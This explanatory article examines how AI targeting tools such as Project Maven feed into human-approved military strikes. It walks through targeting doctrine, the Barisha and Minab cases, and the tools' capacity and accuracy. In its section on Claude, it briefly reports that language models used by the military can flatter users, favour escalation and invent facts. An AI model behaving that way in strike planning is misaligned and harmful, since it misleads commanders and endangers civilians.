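# AI targeting and decision-support systems as channels to lethal force applied by humans

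## How a military strike is decided and where software enters

AI targeting systems search intelligence data for people or objects that an army might attack and propose them to a person. They are a type of decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and proposes options that a person may accept or reject. If someone approves a proposed target, an aircrew, a gun battery or a drone operator carries out the strike. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it.

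Several armed forces already use such software. The United States has the Maven Smart System, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Ukraine uses AI to pick out targets in front-line video. Israel has used AI to find targets in Gaza, and journalists have reported on its systems, called the Gospel and Lavender.

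Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the 2026 war with Iran, has confirmed that his forces use AI tools and has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. That may well be true, but many smaller decisions come before the final one, so it is unclear how much the final decision determines.

### One target, step by step

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Outsiders know it mostly from published doctrine, which describes how staffs should work and is a less reliable guide to how they actually work under pressure. This section follows the cycle through an invented case, a warehouse at the edge of a town where an enemy army stores rockets.

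The targeting cycle starts before anyone has identified a target. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, divides the cycle into six phases. In the first, the commander sets priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and rules on who may approve what. Every later step refers back to this guidance. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says that no potential target "derives its importance merely because it exists". Rockets in a warehouse, for example, matter if destroying them serves the commander's objectives.

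Analysts detect potential targets by going through satellite pictures and drone video, and they have long had more footage than they can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 statement by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, now scan the images first. On the Maven screen, a yellow box appears around each object the model labels as a potential target, and a person checks the label. In the invented case, the boxes would appear around trucks that pull up to the warehouse at night. If the model misses a truck, no box appears around it, and an analyst with too much video may never look at that footage.

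Next, analysts have to establish what the building is. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) lists what they must supply at the basic level: identification, location, function, significance and description. American staff keep this in an electronic target folder, together with legal and planning information on the same object. Function is the hardest of these to establish, because a vision model works from visible features, such as a roof, a vehicle or the outline of a launcher, whereas the warehouse is a target because of what is inside it and who uses it. The US Air Force acknowledges that staff can seldom observe function directly and that conclusions about it can involve speculation. Software helps mostly through fusion, which puts radar, intercepted signals, video and documents on one map, so analysts no longer carry printouts between terminals. This makes gathering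 evidence faster, but a person or program must still infer from trucks seen at night that there are rockets inside.

Nomination puts a person, object or place on a list of proposed targets. American practice uses several lists. The warehouse enters the first as soon as analysts judge it to be a potential target, and moves to a list of candidates once its folder meets a set standard. After validation it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack it (a ban on cluster munitions, for instance). The commanders of the air, land and sea forces then nominate targets from these lists for a given period, and their staffs merge the nominations into one draft in order of priority. Software can rank and compare targets at this stage too. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, includes the creation,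 testing and prioritisation of courses of action among the tasks that AI tools now perform or assist.

Lawyers enter the process at validation, when a board or similar body checks that a candidate target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may shoot. In a formal reservation to the NATO doctrine, the United States describes its practice as a review by intelligence, operations and legal staff. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A further check, called vetting, is optional. In vetting, the intelligence agencies give their view of a target that the commander thinks the staff may have misread. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity, and the agencies' answers do not limit the commander's authority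 to strike.

Expected civilian harm depends on the weapon, so the two are assessed together. Specialists called weaponeers work out which munition, and how many, would produce the wanted damage, and trained staff then estimate the casualties and destruction around the target for each option. The American services have long had models that predict a weapon's effect from the target's size, shape and hardness and the angle and height of delivery. Tools that propose and rank the aircraft or batteries for the job are more recent; a Maven user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. RUSI also lists collateral damage estimates among the tasks with AI assistance. Under the American manual, the decision to strike, or to pass the question upward, must not rest on a mechanical process or on casualty estimates alone. If the expected harm exceeds a set level, the case goes to the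 Secretary of Defense or the President.

The commander can then accept, reject or change the draft target list, but works from condensed information. Targeting staff reduce each target's folder to a brief, planners build a plan from the briefs, and the commander normally hears a summary of the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that removing one seemingly isolated target may make a whole list ineffective. All of this comes from a 2018 manual whose procedure does not depend on AI.

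After approval, a tasking order goes to a unit, such as a squadron, whose planners work out the route and timing. Before release, they or the crew are supposed to confirm that the target is at the location given in the target folder and that hitting it still serves the plan. A Maven user can order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Analysts then assess whether the weapon hit, what it damaged, whether it worked as predicted and who else was harmed, and recommend whether to strike again. AI tools now assist with this assessment too, so software may be involved both in first examining the warehouse and in judging the damage to it. RUSI notes that the role of software varies considerably from task to task, and judges the degree of human oversight in the war in Iran unclear.

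### Days or minutes

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting, which schedules action against known targets in advance. Preparation can start long before a war. American regional commands keep target databases in peacetime, and NATO planners want the groundwork done early because detailed analysis takes so long.

Suppose instead that a truck with a rocket launcher drives out of the warehouse one afternoon, and it is not on any target list. The military handles it through dynamic targeting, the procedure for targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period. The truck may be hidden under a bridge in ten minutes. American forces follow six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces this formula to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the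 Air Force's chief of staff. He predicted that early in the next century American forces would be able to locate, follow and target anything moving on the earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added to the phrase later.

A sensor picks up the launcher (find). Operators determine where and what it is (fix), then keep a camera or radar on it (track). If they lose it, they have to fix it again. Most of the work is in the fourth step, "target", which covers validation, the legal check, the no-strike check, the choice of weapon, the harm estimate and the approval. For the warehouse, these took a whole series of meetings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence as in deliberate targeting, but accept that staff may know a target like the launcher in less detail when they strike it. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out the first five steps by itself,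 with much less coordination and approval.

To limit what must be decided in haste, the US military decides as much as possible beforehand, including what counts as an urgent target, how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and who may give the order. For a fleeting target, much of the human judgement is therefore exercised in writing the guidance, before the target appears. Outsiders cannot follow the procedure much further because the detailed manual that the US services share, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

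According to the US Air Force, both deliberate and dynamic targeting can apply to fixed targets such as buildings and mobile ones such as vehicles, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets and a fixed target can become urgent. In its example, the army wants a bridge destroyed at a set hour to trap an enemy column, but if the column arrives early, the bridge has to be destroyed at once. Some strikes combine the two procedures, as when staff prepare a target deliberately and crews strike it whenever it appears. NATO doctrine has a further category, combat engagement, for troops who are not defending themselves but must act too quickly for even the dynamic procedure.

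Time pressure is the obvious danger in dynamic targeting, while in deliberate targeting the intelligence in a target folder can go out of date. A warehouse that held rockets when the board validated it as a target may hold furniture by the day of the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want the intelligence agencies to have a second chance to raise concerns, especially when considerable time has passed since validation.

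For planned targets, software mainly lets the same staff prepare more target folders. For fleeting targets, it shortens the delay between seeing and shooting. Admiral Cooper has said that AI tools reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. The time saved does not automatically go into checking. Commanders decide whether staff use an extra hour to examine one launcher more carefully or to move on to the next three.

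### In, on and out of the loop

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this wording keeps the 2012 definition. The definition does not require intelligence or learning, so a fairly simple defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself can qualify, while a very capable program that only makes suggestions does not.

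People in this field usually describe the human's role with the metaphor of a loop. With a human in the loop, no strike happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is activated. American policy counts the last two as autonomous weapons and calls the on-the-loop kind "operator-supervised". Decision-support systems such as Maven keep a human in the loop, at least on paper. The three labels don't specify how much time or information the person has.

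The same detection software can sit in any of these arrangements. In a system like Maven, as CSIS describe it, a vision model that recognises rocket-launcher trucks from above puts a yellow box on the screen, and a person checks the label, compares the available aircraft and orders a strike. Suppose engineers copied the same model onto a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, and programmed it to dive on whatever the model labels a launcher with a high enough score. Given the same pictures, both copies would mistake a timber lorry for a launcher equally often, but the munition would hit the lorry without a person checking the label first.

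If the munition sends its picture to an operator who has eight seconds to abort, there is a human on the loop. A few lines of code would make it circle until the operator approves the strike instead. There would then be a human in the loop, and the munition would no longer meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, although the detector would be unchanged and the operator might look at the same picture for the same eight seconds. The Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but a weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use (roughly, one whose targets an operator selects) can skip that review. The copy of the detector that draws boxes for an analyst does not appear to be a weapon system.

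## What it means for a machine's output to steer force

A machine's output steers force when it changes who or what an army strikes, whether or not anyone or anything intends that change. A detector that only draws boxes on an analyst's screen cannot fire at anything, but it steers force if those boxes change whom the army kills. The test is counterfactual, and asks whether the army would have hit the same people and places without the output, given the same staff, commander, weapons and day.

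"Take the output away" can mean that the staff never had the software and watched what footage they could, or that they had it and one box was missing. Analysts without software might have found the truck at the warehouse by watching the road, while analysts who have learned to rely on the boxes might never open that footage. A comparison with staff who never had the system is the fair way to judge whether an army should own it at all. Finding out what a single detection did requires a comparison with the same staff on the same night, minus that detection.

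Control is more than steering, because it requires an aim and the ability to correct course when results depart from that aim. A road map that omits a bridge steers a convoy onto a longer route, but it doesn't control the convoy, because it has no aim and cannot detect where the convoy went. A commander who reads the damage assessment and orders a second strike has control. Showing that an AI's outputs steer force therefore neither requires nor establishes that the AI has aims of its own.

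A machine's output steers force when it changes what people would otherwise have done, and much output does not. If an analyst has already spotted a launcher and the battery is about to fire when a box appears around the launcher on screen, the box only provides information. If the commander had been hesitating and decided to fire because of the box, the same box would have steered the strike. Inspecting the software cannot distinguish the two cases, because its output is the same in both.

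### Which candidates, in what order, and how many

A machine's output steers force most obviously when it determines which candidates people see. A War on the Rocks essay on human oversight warns that AI workflows can "prestructure the decision space", so that the commander sees only the options left after an earlier sorting.

The order in which a system lists targets can also affect who is hit. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reported that Maven uses Claude, a large language model (a model trained on text that answers questions, summarises documents and proposes plans), to rank targets by strategic importance. A ranking changes who is hit only if an army runs out of something, such as missiles, darkness or the commander's attention, before it reaches the end of the list. An army that can strike all 200 targets on a list before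 any of them moves will hit the same targets in any order, but if it has missiles for only 50, the ranking largely determines which ones it hits unless somebody rearranges the list.

In an interview clip played by Democracy Now!, Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which sells Maven, said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the present conflict one person planned twice as many in two weeks. On those figures, the labour per target fell more than a thousandfold. Software alone is unlikely to account for such a large drop. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, for Semafor, that American staff have been compiling target lists for decades. Sankar's one planner may therefore have been drawing on work that other people had already done.

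AI can steer force just by saving time, because when targets move, a faster procedure changes who gets hit. A launcher that will be under a bridge in ten minutes survives a twelve-minute procedure but not a two-minute one. Steering is therefore possible even when AI has only the role that *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes as its main contribution, which is to shorten each stage without replacing any.

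### An invented example with numbers

Suppose sensors pick up 1,000 possible targets in a day (all figures here are invented). The system shows reviewers 120 of them. The reviewers reject 20, and the army strikes the remaining 100. The system made 880 of the 900 exclusions, or about 98 per cent, and the reviewers never saw those possible targets.

The reviewers turned down one nomination in six, which looks conscientious and may well have been. They could catch a farmhouse that the system had wrongly scored as a depot. They had no chance to catch a depot that it had wrongly scored as a farmhouse. (A person probably set the threshold, the score above which an output counts as a proposed target, and that person steered too.)

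How far the system steered force depends on the overlap between the 100 targets struck and those the staff would have struck without it. The 98 per cent does not measure this overlap. If the 880 were tractors and barns that any analyst would have dismissed at a glance, removing the system might change very little. If unaided staff would also have struck 100 targets, 70 of them the same, then the system exposed 30 people or places to attack and spared 30 others. If unaided staff could have worked through only 40 candidates in the day, then at least 60 of the 100 strikes depended on the system, even if its judgement was no better or worse than theirs.

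The reviewers also steered force, since without them the army would have struck 120 targets instead of 100. A person's influence on a strike needn't reduce the software's, so proving that a human made a real difference doesn't rule out that the software did too.

### An informant, a radar and a shuffled list

An informant phones in the address where an enemy commander is sleeping, and aircraft bomb the house. Without the call there would have been no strike, so the tip steered it. The definition evidently covers people, as it should. On 28 February 2026 a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, a toll Military Times attributed to UN and Iranian officials. Former military officials told Albergotti that the cause was a target list that human analysts had compiled and failed to update. If they are right, an old entry in a database steered a missile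 into a school although nobody wanted to hit one. In this respect, steering by software is not new. Unlike a database entry, though, the informant could also have a modest sort of control. If he is using the air force to settle a feud, he can check whether the bomb killed his rival and phone again if it didn't.

A radar alarm meets the test too, because a battery cannot fire at an aircraft its crew doesn't know about. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, most earlier technology only affected the input to a human decision, though radar, which changed how armies recognise targets, and automated air defences went further than the rest, whereas AI "reaches the verdict itself". That is a doubtful description of Maven, since a box around a truck is also an input. Radar can also limit what its operator sees, by filtering out weak echoes as clutter. Including radar may seem to make the definition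 too loose to be useful, but it seems better to include it and compare how much each system steers force. A radar that shows its operator nearly everything flying within range leaves most of the selecting to him, while a system that shows 120 candidates out of 1,000 leaves much less.

A system doesn't need to be intelligent to steer force, and even a list in random order can do it. Suppose a military shuffles a list of 200 approved targets and strikes from the top until it runs out of missiles after the 50th. A different shuffle would have killed different people, so the list steered force even though its order carried no information about the targets and served no aim. Over many shuffles, no kind of target would be struck at a higher rate than any other. A ranking model that always put vehicles above buildings would consistently steer strikes toward vehicles.

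The test also applies to lives saved. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote *Project Maven* (2026), a history of the programme, told Texas Public Radio (2026) about a farmer who walked across a field that American forces were about to strike. She said that people took about 40 seconds to notice him and called off the strike in time, while the AI had detected him very quickly. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, appears to describe the same incident and reports that staff ran Maven on the same video feed as a test, and it found the man in under a second. If they ran it afterwards, Maven played no part in the decision to call off the strike, though it might have done so with a less alert analyst had it been running at the time.

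### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound in the Syrian village of Barisha where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. During the raid, a US helicopter fired on a van on a nearby road, killing two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, and blowing off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat.

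NPR's *Syrians Say U.S. Helicopter Fire Killed Civilians During The Raid On Baghdadi* (2019) made the survivor's claim public that December and backed it with an analysis of photographs of shrapnel and of the van. Barakat said the cousins were driving him home after the three had finished work at an olive press. He said they had no weapons and did not know about the raid. After the first hit they got out of the van, and the helicopter fired again while he was holding his wounded friend.

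US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, investigated and rejected the claim. Its spokesman said in NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) that the van accelerated after warning shots, that the men then ran toward the compound, and that investigators classed them as "enemy combatants" who had shown hostile intent. He conceded that the men had not opened fire and that the military had no evidence of weapons. The investigators never spoke to Barakat.

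NPR later sued for the military's confidential June 2020 assessment and analysed it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). The warning shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. At 15 miles per hour, that gave the driver two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The military's reviewers also counted the published photographs' lack of metadata, the record of time and place stored in an original image file, against the claim. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of the monitoring group Airwars, objects that no demand for metadata seems to appear in 1,300 earlier reviews of civilian harm.

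A second review followed, and Central Command promised a "final determination" of the men's status, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). The military never released the results. The updates on earlier strikes in Iraq and Syria in the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) do not mention the van.

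Maven's reported role became public only in 2026. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published jointly by The Intercept and Airwars, reported that most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, that Maven detected a vehicle people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. He credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's role. Airwars ran the same report as *Maven's dawn*, and *Point, click, destroy*, which also places Maven in the operation, is a review of Manson's book, so the public evidence seems to go back to one journalist. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises Manson's hundreds of interviews and neutral tone, but adds that readers may wonder whether she sometimes received a curated view. People who worked on Maven had some reason to credit it with detecting a van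 that people had missed, since the military said the van was a threat.

Maven steered this strike if nobody would have noticed the van without it. The confidential assessment, which NPR's account does not connect with Maven, gives some reason to doubt that the van would have gone unnoticed. According to its timeline, troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. as it approached a junction where they had just been fighting. They watched it drive 165 metres along a road toward ground troops, who were 344 metres away when it turned. Perhaps they were watching because of Maven's detection. But at 15 miles per hour the van would have reached the ground troops about 50 seconds after turning, and someone would very likely have seen it before then. We can't know how they would have responded. A later sighting might have left even less time for a warning, or the van might have reached soldiers who could see who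 was inside.

So the raid is a plausible but unproven case of steering. A time-stamped record of the detection and of who looked at it would help a good deal in settling the question. If Manson's account is right, the software made no mistake, because it detected a vehicle that was on the road and people decided that the vehicle was hostile.

Such records may not exist for most strikes. The United States may not be logging its use of AI in individual attacks, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. After American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a Central Command official said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets, as Airwars recounts. One of those strikes killed a 20-year-old student in Al Qaim, Iraq, and the military later said it could not tell whether that strike had involved AI, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*.

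Comparing whole periods doesn't solve the problem. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes there in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, and its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to about 0.5. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and Shabibi himself calls it "nigh impossible" to isolate the role of AI. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, which further weakens the comparison.

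### The argument and what would refute it

The case for saying that machine outputs already steer lethal force can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Outputs narrow what humans consider.
2. Human approval adds little independent check.
3. Institutional routine turns approved outputs into strikes.
4. Therefore, outputs steer force.

An army could try to refute premise 1 by having analysts review a random sample of what the system left out. If they hardly ever found anything they would have nominated, or if staff regularly searched beyond the boxes anyway, the narrowing would be harmless or absent. "Narrow" is a slightly awkward word here. The Pentagon started Maven to sort through thousands of hours of drone footage, as Manson writes in Breaking Defense (2026), and people were never going to watch all of it. The system narrows the field relative to everything the sensors recorded,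 but it may widen the field relative to what staff would have reviewed without it. The van at Barisha, if the reporting holds, is an example of widening. Either effect would support the conclusion, which only requires that the output change the set of candidates.

Premise 2 would be false if reviewers had the time, information and authority to find errors, and used them. One test is to plant false targets among the nominations and count how many the reviewers catch using evidence that the system didn't supply. A high rejection rate alone would not show that reviewers catch errors, since the 20 rejected nominations in the invented example might have been correct. One officer described his work with Maven to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." This suggests little scrutiny, but it is only one person's account.

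The argument also depends less on premise 2 than people tend to assume. Even if the reviewers in the invented example had a full day for each nomination and were free to refuse any of them, they would still see only 120 of the 1,000 candidates. Careful approval can stop the army from striking the wrong building on the list, but it cannot add a building that the system left off.

In premise 3, institutional routine means standing procedures by which each office acts on the previous office's product without re-examining it. The premise would be false if planners, lawyers or aircrews often stopped approved targets for reasons of their own. Minab suggests that a late check can achieve little, even when people compiled the target list. Albergotti reported that reviewers would normally have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but that without a comparison of old and new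 satellite pictures they had little reason to doubt the entry. When several steps use AI, a later check may also rely on an algorithm. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes such systems as algorithms chained together, each with its own flaws and feeding the next. Barisha is poor evidence for or against premise 3, because a commander on the spot called in the helicopter attack without going through a chain of offices.

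Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A system could narrow the field, go unchallenged by its reviewers and feed directly into strikes without steering anything, if the staff would have picked exactly the same targets without it. The argument needs a further premise, that people without the output would have chosen differently. This is very likely true when the software multiplies the number of targets or finds things people had missed. It is less obvious when the target is a fixed headquarters that has been in the files for twenty years. An army could test the premise by giving two teams the same day's footage, but only one of them the software, and comparing their target lists. Outsiders can't, because even the number of American strikes that Maven has aided remains classified, as Shabibi notes.

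## Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven is the US Department of Defense's best-known programme for using AI in targeting. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started it in April 2017 and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, in charge of the daily work. The name now covers two things. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, runs NGA Maven, whose computer-vision models produce detections. Staff use the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform, to view those detections together with other data, choose targets and send orders. Journalists often call both "Maven", so a figure they report may count either detections or targets.

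### From drone video to a targeting platform

Cukor's team began with drone video, which people first had to label frame by frame to teach the models to follow vehicles across a desert, according to SpaceNews. In December 2017, after six months' work, the team sent its first product to the Middle East. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, it was an algorithm that identified objects in video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after employees objected to helping the military aim drone strikes. Palantir replaced it soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

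Cukor wanted AI to do more than speed up video analysis. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that Cukor put much of his effort into bypassing the intelligence staff and delivering AI directly to operations, the side of the military that plans and orders strikes. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, was a willing partner. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes how the corps's soldiers developed the platform with at least 21 companies during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Units practised finding, choosing and firing at targets, first in simulations and finally with live rounds against practice targets, while engineers revised the software in 90-day cycles.

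In the summer of 2020, at a base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images, identified a decommissioned tank as a target, and prompted soldiers of the corps to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine gave the US military its first chance to try the software in a ground war between two conventional armies, as The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* notes. The Americans used it to supply Ukraine with what they called "points of interest", and the cloud computing cost $1 million a month, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

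The platform then spread quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. Programs of record have a dedicated line in the defence budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Probasco told DefenseScoop that the platform had lacked formalised training because it was not yet a program of record. Every combatant command was using it by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Many users may therefore have learned on the job.

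### From sensor feed to firing order

Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by Manson that CSIS cites. They include social media posts, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Many of the sources use incompatible formats, so much of the platform's work is converting their data for the shared map. Cukor has said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the time saved comes from ordinary data handling and only some from AI.

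Computer-vision models then search the images. Training one model can take 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, from which it learns what a tank or a launcher typically looks like. For a new picture, such a model normally outputs a rectangle, a label and a score for how well the contents match the label. The user sees only the rectangles that score above a threshold. Sandboxx also credits Maven with telling friends, enemies and civilians apart, but offers no evidence. A model that works from appearance could perhaps recognise a type of tank that only one side uses, but a farmer's pickup and a militia's may look identical from above.

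Next, a person checks the labels. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the procedure in March 2026. Three mouse clicks turned an object on his screen into a "detection", which then moved into a workflow where users plan a strike on it.

A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft or batteries that could carry out the strike. Sandboxx lists flight time, distance, fuel, the suitability of the munition, the weapons already loaded and the position of friendly troops among the factors the algorithm uses. Neither Sandboxx nor CSIS lists expected harm to civilians as a factor, although CSIS says the platform also holds information on civilian populations. Planners may therefore have to consider civilian harm separately when they compare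 the options.

The strike request goes up the chain of command inside the platform, and after approval the order goes to a firing unit. By 2023, according to Sandboxx, Maven could generate fire missions through the Army's artillery software in real operations in Qatar. Stanley said this process used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them. Probasco notes that the manual procedure was slow and prone to error. It probably also meant that more people handled each target and might have noticed something odd about it.

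There is good evidence that these functions exist. Probasco's team attended an exercise in June 2023 and interviewed soldiers and developers, and Stanley demonstrated much the same sequence three years later. How staff use the platform in war is less certain. Central Command has not named Maven among the AI tools it uses against Iran, and Manson identified it through her own reporting. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that viewers had wrongly concluded from it that AI was running the war.

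### What Claude added

Palantir later added large language models to the Maven Smart System through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would offer Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. Claude has supplied the system's language functions since then, although the Pentagon ordered its removal in 2026 over a contract dispute.

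The simplest addition lets users ask questions in plain language. Instead of setting filters on a map, an analyst could ask which vehicles have visited the rocket warehouse since Monday. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. A single detection might show a truck outside the warehouse at two in the morning. A few hundred might show that trucks come on the nights before rocket attacks, which is much better evidence of what the building is for. But any such pattern depends on the accuracy of the detections. If the detector regularly misclassifies timber lorries as military trucks, the pattern may only reflect timber deliveries.

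Batir said that the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action (plans for what to do next). These uses go well beyond search, and an analyst can't check a claim about an enemy's intentions against a picture, as they can with a label.

The evidence for these functions is weaker than for computer vision, because much of it comes from Palantir. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several courses of action and starts to carry one out from the same screen, but the company was illustrating functions it still planned to build. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents on tools that let users analyse their own documents, work with interactive assistants and build new functions without writing code. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes assistants that use drone detections to recommend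 next steps. Together with Batir's account, this evidence makes it likely that staff can ask the software for a plan, but it does not show how often they ask or how often they adopt the plan.

The military knows that language models can flatter the user, favour escalation and invent facts, but it does not yet have sufficient fixes, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

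### What the capacity figures count

Officials, journalists and Palantir have published several impressive figures for Maven that measure very different things. The most official are in *National Security Space Programs*, Markham's (2026) testimony to Congress as deputy director of NGA.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | Staff in a targeting cell that performed equally well, in exercises | Probasco |
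| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target, as a goal for the future | Probasco |
| 1,000 a day, then 5,000 | Targets the system could process, before and after language models | GZERO Media |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck with Maven's help at the start of the Iran war | CSIS |
| Up to 80 per cent less | Time to detect an object of interest, in some cases | Markham |
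| About 30 per cent | Share of basic analytic work that NGA's automated tools do | Markham |

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is about staffing. The larger group handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and many regard it as the most efficient targeting cell in American military history. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched its performance in the exercises, but she does not say how performance was measured. Exercises are also easier than war in some respects, since no real civilians live next to a practice target. Palantir's chief architect for Maven, Chad Wahlquist, later said that he had seen statistics in which 20 people did the targeting work of 2,000 intelligence officers. His numbers match Probasco's so closely that they probably come from the same exercises, so they provide little independent confirmation.

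The hourly figure has changed as it has been repeated. Probasco wrote in 2024 that Army leaders hoped firing units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. Sandboxx presents 1,000 nominations an hour as something Maven can already do. If a cell of 20 people did nothing but make 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That might be enough time to rule out a tractor as a target, but it would be very little for working out who is inside a house.

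Manson reported the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. An unnamed NGA official also told her that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, so the two fivefold figures may well be the same claim. "Process" could mean anything from putting a target on a map to preparing a complete strike plan, but it clearly doesn't mean "strike". In early April 2026, after almost six weeks of war, Manson put the number of targets struck in Iran at more than 12,000, or about 300 a day. Either the system was running far below capacity or most of the targets it processed were never hit.

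The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many targets the software recommended in a month, how many of those people rejected and how many the military then struck. These numbers would be more useful than any of the figures above, because outsiders could use them to begin to estimate what the human check contributes.

### How often the detections are right

The earliest accuracy figure comes from the first combat trials. Trajectory Magazine reports that after a week in the Middle East, the ScanEagle algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Models often did worse when the surroundings changed. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Ukrainian snow and Russian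 tanks with their turrets blown off also caused trouble.

The only public comparison with human analysts seems to date from 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg reported these figures, and a newsletter article, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, repeated them and added that the training data consisted mostly of desert scenes. The 80 per cent result from 2017 and the 60 per cent result from 2024 probably came from tests on different images and objects, so they are not evidence of a decline.

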